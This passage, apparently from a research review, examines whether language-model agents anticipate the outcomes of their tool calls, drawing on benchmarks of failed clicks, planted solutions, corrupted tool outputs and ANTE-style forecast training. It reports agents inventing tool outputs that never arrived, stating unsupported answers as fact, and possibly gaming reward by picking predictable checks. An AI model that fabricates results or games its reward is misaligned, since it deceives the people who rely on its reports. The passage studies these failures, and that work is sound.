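| 60% | 60% | 60% | It ignores what it reads |
| 60% | 90% | 60% | It accepts true predictions and rejects false ones |
| 95% | 95% | 30% | It already chose well but follows what it reads |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | It chooses well whatever it reads |

Without the swapped predictions, the last two agents would look the same, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that both ignore what they read. An agent that accepts only the true predictions must have some information of its own about the results, even if it doesn't use it when no prediction is given. An agent that always chooses well might be predicting the results itself or following a good habit.

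*Agentic Critical Training* (2026) did something similar with 400 pairs of ALFWorld actions, inserting a plausible but incorrect argument for the wrong action in each pair. The original model chose the wrong action in 81.75% of cases. After the model was trained to judge actions, the rate fell to 28.25%. The inserted arguments didn't necessarily include a predicted observation, so this is only indirect evidence about false predictions.

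In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) came closer to the full check. They asked thirteen models to choose among four designs for a system that runs language models on servers. They gave the models no simulator, an accurate one, or one with a deliberate error in its code. The models could inspect the code, but nobody told them that anything was wrong.

The faulty simulator's predictions were always off, but its recommended design was the best one in half of the 58 problems. For example, a simulator might not account for several data transfers sharing one connection. With light traffic, this would change the predicted delays but not the recommended design, while heavy traffic might make the wrong design look best. A model that always followed the recommendation would therefore score 50%, and so would one that could spot the error but not work out whether it made the recommendation wrong.

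Without a simulator, every model scored close to chance. With the accurate simulator, all but Grok 4.7 were nearly perfect. With the faulty one, most scored closer to 50%, which a model would get by always following the recommendation. GPT-6 Sol was right on about 95% of the problems where the recommendation was sound but only 37% of those where it was wrong. For Grok 4.7, the figures were 77% and 57%. Only GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol scored nearly as well with the faulty simulator as with the accurate one. Some models identified the error and still chose the wrong design.

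Hwang and colleagues also gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, the faulty simulator's code, cost figures and configuration without its predictions. Both models chose about as well as they did when they had the predictions too, or better. Adding only the predictions lowered their scores. The predictions made GPT-5.6 Sol relatively better at problems where the recommendation was sound, as one would expect if it trusted them, but had the opposite effect on GPT-6.1 Sol. With the code, both models could evidently work out enough about the designs to choose without a stated prediction, but an agent facing an unfamiliar website or server rarely has the code that determines how the site or server will respond.

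## Observing how the agent responds to an unexpected result

If an agent predicts one result and gets another, the difference should affect what it does next. Suppose the coding agent changes the date library's helper function and runs both tests, and the local test fails. The agent should look for the cause if it expected a pass, but continue with its plan if it expected the failure and intended to repair the test afterwards. A researcher can therefore change what the environment returns and watch the agent's next action, without interrupting the run to ask for a prediction.

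An agent can respond to a bad result without having predicted a good one. For example, it may have learned to investigate whenever a log contains the word "FAILED". The most informative results look normal and would surprise only an agent that expected something else.

### Measuring surprise

Surprisal measures how improbable a result was according to the model. If the model assigned probability p to a result, the result's surprisal is −log₂ p bits. A result with probability 0.9 has a surprisal of 0.15 bits, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprisal of 6.6 bits.

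A language model gives each token of a test log a probability as it reads, so a researcher can find the surprisal of the whole log by adding up the surprisal of its tokens:

surprisal(o | h, a) = −Σ log₂ p(oᵢ | h, a, o₁ … oᵢ₋₁)

The total surprisal of a log can be misleading. If the log includes a process number that is equally likely to be any of 100,000 values, that number adds 16.6 bits to the total, even though it gives the agent no reason to change its plan. It is better to compare the probabilities of particular outcomes, such as "passed" and "failed" at the point where the log reports the result of the local test.

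High surprisal doesn't show that the agent treated the result as a sign that its own prediction was wrong. The model would assign the same probabilities if it read the finished transcript without having chosen any of the actions. It could compare its earlier prediction with the token that appeared, but it doesn't have to.

An unexpected result doesn't change the model's weights. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that a language model in use is a fixed function from its context to next-token probabilities, and an observation only adds to the context. A surprise can therefore affect the rest of a run only by changing what the model computes from the longer context. Researchers mostly look for this effect in the agent's behaviour.

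### A click that does nothing

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how models respond when an action has no effect. In one group of tasks, an agent has to message several colleagues and clicks on the name of the next one. The researchers replaced the page that should have followed with a copy of the page before the click, so the conversation with the previous colleague was still open. They then gave each model this history and asked for the next action.

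A judge model scored the response. The published averages fit a test of 78 cases, which gives these counts for four of the models:

| Model | Recognised that the click had failed | Acted suitably without mentioning the failure | Scored as a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45 | 17 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 42 | 6 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 27 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 | 9 | 44 |

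Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest hallucination rate of any model, at 20.5%, and Llama 3.1 70B had the joint highest, at 56.4%. In a typical hallucination, the agent reasoned that "we should now be in a chat window with Huang Jie" and wrote its message, although the page showed someone else's conversation. In one task, the same mistake would send one employee's password to another.

The middle column is weak evidence of a comparison, because an agent that looked only at the current page would also see the wrong conversation and click on the right name. Explicit recognition is better evidence, because the agent has to compare the page with what the click should have done.

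However, Llama 3.3 70B had produced the histories in the messaging tasks, so most of the models were judging a click they hadn't chosen. They could have read both the click and the resulting page before working out what the click should have done. The test shows that models can often detect a failed action, but not that they predict the page before it arrives.

The rates are also approximate, because the judge agreed with people's scores only 75.6% of the time on a sample from the whole benchmark. Some of the reported hallucinations also come from agents that noticed the problem and then gave up or invented the missing data. All of these models are now several generations old, and newer ones may do better.

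### Ignoring a solution in plain view

*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, April 2026) tested how agents respond to a helpful surprise by planting a complete solution to each task in the agent's environment. On Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, the solution was in a file named `solution.sh` in the working folder. On AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks such as managing email, it was available through a command whose description said it would return the complete solution.

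The table gives the range across three models: gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Command A Reasoning that the researchers fine-tuned on terminal tasks. They counted a solution as found when it appeared in an observation, and as used when the agent read it, ran it or called the command.

| Benchmark | Runs that found the solution | Runs that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
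| SWE-bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

Three things affected how often agents used the solution:

- **Tools.** On SWE-bench Verified, gpt-oss-120b used it in 17.4% of runs when it had only a command line, but 11.3% when it also had a file editor. With a different program around the model, the rate fell from 16.0% to 8.4%. Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents apply a dedicated editor in a practised way without first examining their surroundings.
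- **Reasoning.** On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used 18% of the solutions it found with low reasoning effort, 37% with medium effort and 46% with high effort. On AppWorld, the rate stayed near zero at every level.
- **Training data.** Training Command A Reasoning on AppWorld tasks made it better at them than training on a broader set of terminal tasks, with 44.2% success compared with 34.5%. But it then used the planted solution in only 3.7% of runs, compared with 6.3%.

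The agents could use a solution when something drew their attention to it. When gpt-oss-120b found the file, a message asking it to reflect on its observations raised its use of the solution on Terminal-Bench from 37% to 53%. Telling it at the start to find and run the file raised use to 95%.

Distrust doesn't seem to explain why the agents ignored the solutions. A judge model read the reasoning in the three turns after each discovery and found no run in which gpt-oss-120b or GLM-4.7 suspected a trap. On SWE-bench Verified, both models failed to mention the solution in over 96% of the runs in which they found it but didn't use it.

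Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents use the environment to fetch expected information but don't revise their strategy when they meet something unexpected. They suggest this is because the transcripts agents are trained on rarely contain observations that contradict the plan. That explanation is plausible, but they assumed the solutions were unexpected and didn't measure surprisal. An agent that lists a folder may expect a list of file names without predicting which ones, so `solution.sh` would be new information but wouldn't contradict anything the agent expected. The agents clearly overlooked something useful, but that could happen whether or not they predict the results of their actions.

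Prompting gpt-oss-120b to compare each output with the result it had expected comes closer to testing prediction, but it had little effect. The model used the solution on Terminal-Bench 30.6% of the time, compared with 29.3% when it was prompted only to explore.

### Tools that return wrong values

A corrupted result is a better test if the agent had reason to expect the correct one. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) inserted a single fault into runs on simulated services such as travel booking and share trading. Some faults produced an explicit error, such as a timeout. In others, the call appeared to succeed but returned a wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. A judge that didn't know about the faults then decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

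Across six models, agents did so for 91.3% of the explicit errors, 58.8% of the corrupted values and 26.8% of normal results. If the 26.8% false-alarm rate applied to all results, the agents really detected about 88% of the errors and 44% of the corrupted values.

An agent can respond to an error message without comparing it with anything. To detect a corrupted value, the agent must compare it with something, but that need not be a prediction. For example, an agent that reads a fuel level higher than the capacity of the car's tank can notice the contradiction even if it never considered beforehand what the level would be.

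Kraishan also added a line to the prompt telling two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check after every call whether the result was what they expected. The models detected 59.6% of the corrupted values with this line and 60.6% without it. Either they had no useful expectations to compare the results with, or a general instruction wasn't enough to make them do the comparison in the middle of a task.

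Reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than similar models without extended reasoning, but they changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The second figure is hard to interpret because any action that differs from the faulty call counts as a change of plan, even if the agent accepted a corrupted value and moved on to its next step. For the first figure, an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it would count as having missed it.

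Sometimes the agent has nothing to compare a wrong value with. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) found that catching plausible corrupted values requires an external reference. An agent that looks up a share price for the first time can't be expected to know that it is 20% too high.

An agent could detect other errors itself by checking whether results are consistent with each other. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) gives the example that the number of records that meet a condition plus the number that don't should equal the total. If a database reports 40 paid orders, 25 unpaid orders and 80 orders in all, at least one of the numbers is wrong.

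Missing data can be harder to notice. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on file, database and web tasks with deliberate faults. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended with a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. In one case, an agent added up half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750.

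The researchers call this "silent ingestion" because the agent accepts the faulty data without question. But if the agent didn't know how many rows to expect, the shortened table could match its prediction. A fairer test of anticipation would give the number of rows earlier in the history.

Written reasoning seems to help agents notice unexpected results. When Kaynar and colleagues made the agents act without it, the rate of wrong answers for incomplete data rose from 38% to 52%. This need not contradict Kraishan's result, because Kraishan compared different models, whereas Kaynar and colleagues compared the same models with and without reasoning.

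### Reporting results that never arrived

An agent may also report a result when the tool has returned nothing. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run Python code, although it had no tool for doing so.

Kaynar and colleagues reported the closest later rates, from runs in which they blocked access to the data. Agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer in 15.3% of runs where the operating system denied permission and in 13.2% of runs where a service required a login. These figures may overstate how often agents invented a result, because an agent could have gotten a wrong answer from another source.

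yurukusa (2026) is an independent web page that collects user reports about Claude Opus 4.8. According to the page, when a tool call doesn't run, the model sometimes writes the output it expected instead of saying that nothing ran. These reports don't come from a controlled test, so they can't establish how often this happens.

An invented result of this kind may be good evidence that the agent made a prediction, since the contents must come from somewhere. But it is evidence against the agent having a working way to check its predictions against what it observes. If the agent writes "both tests passed" and treats this as the log, it has no separate observation that could show the prediction was wrong.

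Later steps may rely on the invented log. Surprisal wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model tends to give high probability to text it has just written.

Agents may also invent some answers only when they have to report something, without having expected them earlier in the run. Kaynar and colleagues added an instruction to report unavailable data and never make up a value. It didn't help when the data was incomplete, but it reduced the rate of invented answers from 15% to 6% when permission was denied. In many of the runs where permission was denied, the agents could evidently tell that the data was missing but gave an answer anyway.

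### Explaining a missing response

When an agent doesn't respond to an unexpected result, there are at least three possible explanations. It may have had no expectation, as when it lists a folder without predicting the file names. It may have had an expectation but not compared it with the result, like the agent that assumed it was in the right chat window. Or it may have noticed the difference and judged it irrelevant. For example, in 45% of the Terminal-Bench runs where gpt-oss-120b found the planted solution file and left it alone, it mentioned the solution without planning to use it.

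An agent can also detect a problem without acting on it. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement*, agents still gave wrong answers 70.1% of the time after receiving a warning about a suspect value. When the prompt also allowed them to answer "cannot be determined", the rate fell to 18.2%. Many of the agents had apparently behaved as if they had to give a number, so the 70.1% figure doesn't show that they ignored the warning.

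To separate the three explanations, a researcher needs results that look normal on their own and are wrong only given what the agent should expect. For example, an agent could read a short script that adds either 1 or 2 to its input, then run it with the input 3, while the researcher controls the output.

| What the script does | Output the agent receives | Matches the script? |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 | 4 | Yes |
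| Adds 1 | 5 | No |
| Adds 2 | 4 | No |
| Adds 2 | 5 | Yes |

Each output is right for one script and wrong for the other, and neither looks like an error. If the agent rechecks the script more often after the wrong output, it must have compared the output with what the script should do.

If the agent doesn't recheck an unexpected output, probes could help explain why. If a probe can read the expected output from the activations before the real output arrives, that is evidence that the agent had an expectation. A second probe could look for a mismatch after the output arrives. If only the first probe succeeded, the agent probably had an expectation but didn't compare it with the output. If both succeeded, the researcher could make the output matter more, for instance by having the agent use it to decide which file to delete. An agent that had noticed the mismatch but thought it unimportant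 should then respond to it.

If neither probe succeeded, the agent might still have had an expectation in a form the probes couldn't read. Amayuelas and colleagues recommend similar caution about curiosity. When the relevant computation may happen inside a model, they conclude that curiosity "has not been demonstrated", not that it is absent.

Bickhard requires the system itself to detect its error, and a successful probe isn't enough to show this. The mismatch has to affect the agent's later processing, and Yuan and colleagues' work on mathematical errors suggests that a signal a probe can read may not do so. Correction by an outside monitor doesn't meet the requirement either. Kaynar and colleagues reduced wrong and unsupported answers from 17.3% to 10.8% across all faults by having a second model check the agents' work, but that model detected the errors for the agents. An agent that rechecks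 the script unprompted comes closer to meeting this requirement, because its own processing has registered the mismatch and changed its next action.

The agent could still have worked out the correct output only after seeing the wrong one. To test whether it predicted the output earlier, the researcher could let it run the script that adds 1 and, before the output arrives, patch in activations from the end of the same call in a run where the script adds 2. If the agent then treated the correct output, 4, as a mistake, the patch would probably have changed its expectation to 5. As a control, the researcher could patch in activations from a run where the script adds 2 to an input of 2. That script also prints 4, so this patch shouldn't make the agent recheck. If the first patch had no effect, the agent might have reread the script after the output arrived.

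## Training an agent to predict, and judging what the gains show

Several groups have trained agents with an added loss or reward for prediction. If an agent then completes more tasks, it may be using its predictions to choose actions. But this training changes the whole model, so the agent could also improve for other reasons.

### Predicting the result of a finished action

The simplest method restores the loss on observations during reinforcement learning. ECHO, a method for terminal agents that Shrivastava and colleagues published in 2026, does this, as does *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*. The general form is

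loss = L_act − (λ / N) Σ log p(oᵢ | h, a, o₁ … oᵢ₋₁)

Here L_act is the usual reinforcement learning loss, N is the number of observation tokens, and λ is again the weight on predicting them.

*ANTE* reports that Qwen3.5-9B completed 21.4% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 after training with ECHO's loss, compared with 16.9% for the original model and 18.0% for an agent trained on task success alone. The two trained agents aren't well matched, because only the one trained on task success alone was first fine-tuned on successful runs. The percentages are consistent with a test of 89 tasks, so the gap between these agents would be only three tasks.

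*World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents* (Guo, Domingues and colleagues, 2025) introduces DyMo, a method that trains a model to write a tool call y for a request x and, as a separate task, to predict the environment's response z. During reinforcement learning, DyMo adds −Σ log p(z | x, y) to the usual loss. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool calls, a small Cohere model scored 83.62 with this term and 81.23 without it.

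However, z is a message from the benchmark's checker that the call passed or failed, so the model learns to judge its own calls without having to predict what a tool would return. After fine-tuning, its judgements were right 93.6% of the time, compared with about 71% for always naming the more common outcome.

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) puts the prediction stage before the action training. In this method, RWML, the model first collects its own runs. It then receives a history and an action from one of these runs, reasons, and writes a predicted next state ŝ. An embedding model E, which turns a text into a vector that reflects its meaning, compares the prediction with the real state s:

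reward = 1 if 1 − cos(E(ŝ), E(s)) < τ, and 0 otherwise

A prediction in different words can therefore earn the full reward. The agent then undergoes ordinary reinforcement learning on task success. On ALFWorld, the final agent completed 87.9% of tasks, compared with 81.0% for an agent that skipped the prediction stage. On τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, the figures were 43.7% and 38.0%.

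All these methods train the model to predict the result of an action it has already written. The agents don't have to write a prediction when they act, so the gains must come from changes in the model's weights.

### A forecast before the tool call

In ANTE, the agent writes a summary, forecasts and a decision just before each tool call. The test forecast is PASS, FAIL or NA, and the decision is TRUST or ABSTAIN. An agent that chooses ABSTAIN still makes a forecast and acts, so the decision only expresses confidence. An agent can also choose TRUST when it forecasts FAIL.

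In one recorded run, the agent wrote a script to reproduce a bug in the web library aiohttp. It then wrote "Let me run this to confirm the failure", forecast FAIL with a clean exit, abstained, and ran the script. A fixed program then read the real outcome from the output, which it could do because the agent's instructions require such scripts to end with a line that gives the verdict.

In *ANTE*, when the agent edits a file, it forecasts only whether the edit command will run. The instructions separate checks, such as running a test, from all other actions, and the test forecast must be NA for anything that isn't a check. Only 20.8% of the steps in the fine-tuning data were checks. The paper's opening illustration shows an agent foreseeing that an edit will break other tests, but the agent has no forecast field for this when it makes the edit. It can't put the prediction in the summary either,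 because the instructions limit the summary to the past and present.

If the agent edits the date library's helper function in one step and runs the tests in the next, ANTE would score its test forecast only in the second step, after the edit. The agent may have considered what the edit could break before making it, but nothing would check that reasoning.

The forecast can also come too late to influence even the decision to run a check. In the aiohttp run, the agent forecast the result only after announcing that it would run the script. But the forecast stays in the context, so it could still affect later actions.

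### How execution settles the forecast

ANTE's training starts with 12,500 successful runs on software repositories. The researchers filled in the forecasts afterwards from the real results, including results the history didn't determine. They also marked every check ABSTAIN. Fine-tuning on these runs teaches the model the format and gives it a first attempt at forecasting.

Reinforcement learning then lets the agent make its own forecasts. The prediction loss is

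L_pred = −(1 / Z) Σ log p(y | c)

where y is the real outcome, c contains the history, reasoning and summary, and Z is the number of tokens that the reinforcement learning loss trains. Only L_pred directly trains the forecast values. The task reward doesn't, because an agent could otherwise hide a test's output and collect credit for correctly forecasting NA.

The decision to trust or abstain has its own reward on checks that produce a clear result:

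| Decision | Forecast | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Right, and the command ran cleanly | +0.05 |
| Trust | Right, but the command crashed | 0 |
| Trust | Wrong | −0.0625 |
| Abstain | Right or wrong | −0.02 |

Ignoring crashes, trusting a forecast that is right with probability p has an expected reward of 0.05p − 0.0625(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 0.56. Abstaining has a reward of −0.02, so trusting is better whenever p is above 0.38, and choosing TRUST therefore doesn't imply much confidence in the forecast.

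Ordinary reinforcement learning of this type gives every step of a run the same credit. ANTE adjusts the credit for checks using W, the sum of the decision rewards from that step to the end of the run:

S = W − ½(V + Q)

V is the average W, across all attempts at the task, for steps with the same forecast. Q is the average for steps that also have the same decision.

*ANTE* gives an example with three attempts, one of them successful. In the successful attempt, the agent trusts a correct forecast of FAIL and abstains at its last check, so W = 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03. With V = −0.019 and Q = 0.009, S is about 0.035. Dividing S by the method's minimum scale of 0.1125 gives 0.31. The attempt's ordinary credit is its reward minus the average, 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Adding the two gives the step a credit of about 0.98.

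This extra credit depends on whether the agent's forecasts came true and doesn't directly measure progress towards a fix, so an agent could earn more of it by choosing checks with predictable results. The share of forecasts that received a score stayed steady during training, which is some evidence that the agent didn't pad its runs with extra checks. It could still have switched to checks with results that were easier to predict.

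### Whether the forecasts became more accurate

At 32 billion parameters, the share of correct forecasts on these checks rose from 44% to 69% during reinforcement learning. That is a large improvement, but it should be compared with a simple rule, such as always forecasting FAIL. In the fine-tuning data, the definite forecasts were 26,751 PASS and 15,925 FAIL. About 12,500 of them were for final submissions, which were probably nearly all PASS. Excluding those leaves FAIL as the right answer for about 53% of the checks, so this rule would have beaten the 44% starting point on those runs.

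A slightly better rule would be to forecast FAIL before the agent's first edit and PASS afterwards. This might do quite well, because agents often run a script to confirm a bug and run it again after the fix. *ANTE* doesn't compare its forecasts with either rule. The mix of outcomes can also change during training, since an agent that writes better fixes will pass more tests.

The forecasts were right about whether a run had solved its task 73.2% of the time, compared with about 57% for always predicting success. But an agent at the end of a run has seen its own test results, so this figure shows that it can assess finished work, which is easier than predicting what an edit will do.

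### Where the improvement came from

*ANTE* compares four agents trained on the same tasks. The reactive agent writes no block, and the retrospective agent writes only the summary. A third agent writes the full block and trains with the prediction loss, but receives no decision reward or step-level credit. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each agent solved.

| Agent after reinforcement learning | 7B | 14B | 32B |
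|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 24.4 | 41.8 | 51.0 |
| Retrospective | 25.2 | 43.4 | 52.4 |
| ANTE without step-level credit | 25.4 | 43.6 | 54.2 |
| Full ANTE | 27.2 | 46.2 | 57.2 |

The full agent beats the reactive one by 6.2 points at 32B. The summary adds 1.4 of those points, the forecast, decision and prediction loss together add 1.8, and the decision reward and step-level credit add 3.0. The forecast, decision and prediction loss are the part of the method that most resembles anticipation, and at the two smaller sizes they add only 0.2 points to what the summary achieves, or one task out of 500.

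The reported standard errors at 32B are 0.6 points for the reactive agent and 1.1 for full ANTE, based on three evaluation runs of each. All the scores in the table are multiples of 0.2, as single runs on 500 tasks would produce. If they are single runs, their standard errors are √3 times larger, and the 6.2-point gap has a standard error of about 2.2. The overall gain would still be fairly convincing, but the smaller differences between neighbouring rows would not. The standard errors also come from one trained copy of each agent, so they leave out differences between training runs. The four agents rank in the same order at every model size, which gives the results some support.

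The forecasts' contribution looks even less certain before reinforcement learning. The researchers tested the fine-tuned ANTE model with and without the instructions to write the block.

| Agent after fine-tuning only | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 23.4 | 40.4 | 45.8 |
| ANTE model, no block | 22.2 | 40.2 | 48.8 |
| ANTE model, with block | 24.8 | 41.4 | 46.4 |

At 32B, the model scored 2.4 points lower when it wrote forecasts than when it didn't. Without them, it still beat the reactive agent by 3.0 points, which would make sense if training on forecasts had improved the model in some other way. The 7B results point in the opposite direction, and none of the differences is large enough to be conclusive. The same comparison would be more useful after reinforcement learning, because the forecasts are more accurate by then. If the full agent still scored 57.2% without writing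 forecasts, writing them during the run couldn't explain its advantage.

### Better forecasts, better representations or better credit

Three explanations fit these gains. The agent may use its forecasts to choose actions. Learning to predict may improve the internal representations that all its decisions depend on. Or the extra rewards may make reinforcement learning more efficient, even if the agent never uses a forecast when it acts.

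RWML gives the best evidence that prediction training can help without written forecasts. Prediction training alone, before any training on task success, raised the success rate from 13.0% to 32.6% on ALFWorld and from 31.9% to 38.8% on τ²-Bench. A control model trained on the same data with the same budget, but rewarded only for the format of its answers, reached just 15.1% and 32.2%. Extra practice with the environment's text therefore doesn't explain the improvement.

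The agents' share of invalid or inefficient actions also fell from 59.3% to 39.5% on ALFWorld, and their share of invalid tool calls fell from 24.9% to 8.8% on τ²-Bench. An agent might avoid an invalid call because it expects an error, but it might equally have learned the correct names and arguments while predicting results and no longer consider the invalid call.

Learning to predict doesn't always help. When *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* used the same data to train a model on the exact text of the next state, success on ALFWorld fell from 13.0% to 2.8%. Reinforcement learning on task success then raised it to 80.4%, no better than skipping the prediction stage. This model also lost more of its general knowledge than the RWML model did. Its score on MMLU-Redux, a broad knowledge test, fell from 77.3% to 67.2%, while the RWML model scored 74.9%. The failure may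 come from training on exact wording or from the lack of reasoning before each prediction, since the two methods differ in both respects.

ANTE also outperformed the reactive agent on tasks where it didn't write forecasts. With an ordinary prompt, the 32B ANTE model averaged 83.3% on eleven reasoning benchmarks, against the reactive agent's 77.1%. This suggests that ANTE's gains come from a general change in the model rather than from writing forecasts. But the largest gain, 16.7 points on a mathematics competition, amounts to five problems out of 30. The gain on predicting what short Python functions return was only 1.8 points, though the reactive model already scored 83.6% there. Without scores for the original Qwen3-32B, it is unclear whether ANTE improved the model's reasoning or just damaged it less than the reactive training did.

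At 32B, full ANTE scores 3.0 points higher than the version without step-level credit, which gives the credit explanation some support. But this comparison adds the reward for trusting correct forecasts and the finer division of credit at the same time, so it can't separate their effects. A useful control would give the reactive agent extra credit for individual steps based on its real test results, with no forecasts. If it matched ANTE, the more detailed feedback would probably be enough to explain the gain.

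*ANTE* illustrates forecasting with a bug in the Python library Requests, where uploading a file with a Unicode method name causes a crash. The reactive agent converts the name to bytes, which Python 3 rejects. ANTE's block describes the bug as specific to Python 2, and its agent chooses a fix that works in both versions. This description must have been in the block's summary, because the other fields allow only fixed values. ANTE's agent evidently understood the bug better, but the example doesn't show that a forecast of the test result changed its fix.

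### Selecting an action by its forecast

Software can also use an agent's forecasts to choose its actions. In ANTE's test-time method, the agent drafts an action as usual. If it abstains or forecasts a failure, the software samples three alternatives, each with its own reasoning and forecasts. A fixed rule scores the forecasts, giving 3 points for PASS, 1 for NA and 0 for FAIL, plus 1 for a clean exit. The software executes the candidate with the highest score and keeps the original if there is a tie.

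Selection raised success from 27.2% to 28.6% at 7B, from 46.2% to 48.6% at 14B, and from 57.2% to 57.8% at 32B, or by 7, 12 and 3 tasks. The standard errors for ANTE without selection are 1.7, 0.9 and 1.1 points. If the published scores come from single runs, the standard errors would be about 2.9, 1.6 and 1.9 points, and no single gain would be clearly larger than ordinary variation between runs, although all three are positive. Selection requires fairly little extra computation. It used 31% more tokens at 7B, whereas making four full attempts used more than four times as many.

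*ANTE* includes a bound on how much value a selector can lose by trusting imperfect predictions:

loss ≤ U × (√(d₁/2) + √(d₂/2))

U is the highest possible score. d₁ and d₂ are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how much two probability distributions differ. Here they measure the prediction error for the best candidate and the chosen one. If both candidates really have a 60% chance of passing and the model predicts 50%, each divergence is 0.02. With U = 4, the bound is 0.8 points.

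The actual rule uses a single written forecast instead of a probability, which adds more error. Suppose four candidates each have a 50% chance of passing, and the model writes PASS for each with probability 0.5. At least one will get a PASS forecast 94% of the time, but choosing that candidate doesn't improve the chance of passing. The rule also undervalues useful failures. For example, running a script to confirm a bug scores 1 if the agent forecasts FAIL with a clean exit, while viewing a file scores 2.

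In one example from Django, four candidates scored 4, 2, 1 and 0. The highest-scoring candidate included a forecast that a reproduction script would pass. The script instead reported failures, which confirmed the bug, and the agent went on to solve the task. Selection may have helped even though the forecast was wrong.

Guo and colleagues found a clearer benefit in single tool calls. Their model wrote several calls, estimated whether each would pass the checker, and kept the one it rated most likely to pass. The score rose from 85.77 with one candidate to 90.69 with 64. The estimates must have contained useful information, since the model had no access to the checker when it chose.

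A rule makes the choice in both methods, so the gains don't show that the model itself uses its forecasts. For ANTE, a control that chose at random among the same four candidates would also help show how much of the gain comes from the forecasts and how much from reconsidering a doubtful action.

### Flipping the forecast

A researcher can test whether a written forecast guides the agent itself by changing the forecast and seeing what the agent does. *ANTE* reports no such test, although its format makes one easy to run. The researcher would stop the agent just after it writes its forecast, change PASS to FAIL or the reverse, keep the history, reasoning, summary and decision the same, and then let the agent write its tool call.

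The call may change anyway if the software samples tokens at random, so the researcher should also restart the agent with its original forecast:

effect = P(call changes | forecast flipped) − P(call changes | forecast unchanged)

If the call changes in 25% of the flipped cases and 10% of the unchanged ones, the effect is 15 percentage points. Two calls that differ only in spacing or quotation marks should count as the same.

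A flipped forecast may also contradict the agent's reasoning. If the agent has just written that the tests should pass, the word FAIL could make it stop and reconsider because the text no longer makes sense. The best steps to test would be those where the reasoning doesn't mention the expected result. As a further control, the researcher could take a detail in the summary that has no bearing on the action and change it so that it contradicts the reasoning in a similar way.

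The direction of the change matters as much as its frequency. In the earlier date library example, the agent edits the helper function 70% of the time, and the local test breaks with probability 0.8 after that edit and 0.05 after the other. Suppose one call makes the edit and runs the local test, and the researcher changes the forecast to FAIL before the agent has chosen an edit. An agent that uses the forecast to avoid damage should become less likely to edit the helper.

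An agent that only imitates its training data could do the opposite. The forecasts in ANTE's fine-tuning data came from the real results, so FAIL always preceded an action that failed. If a model learned this pattern from the date-library edits, its chance of editing the helper after writing FAIL would be

(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.05) ≈ 0.97

After the agent writes PASS, the figure would be about 0.33. The forecast would strongly affect the call, but because the agent would choose an action to fit it. Reinforcement learning might or might not remove this tendency. A researcher who counted only the changed calls would mistake this tendency for foresight.

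The experiment should also vary where the forecast appears. If the reasoning has already named the command, flipping the forecast is unlikely to change it. The agents that produced ANTE's fine-tuning data wrote the forecast block at the start of each response, and the researchers moved it to after the reasoning. A version trained with the block at the start could reason about its forecast before choosing a command. If flipping the forecast changed the command only in this version, the usual forecast probably comes too late to affect the choice.

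If flipping the forecast had no effect in either version, an expectation in the agent's activations might still guide its actions. The written forecast could be a report of that expectation, and changing the report would not change the expectation itself. To test this, the researcher would have to change the activations before the agent writes the forecast and check whether the forecast and the tool call change together.
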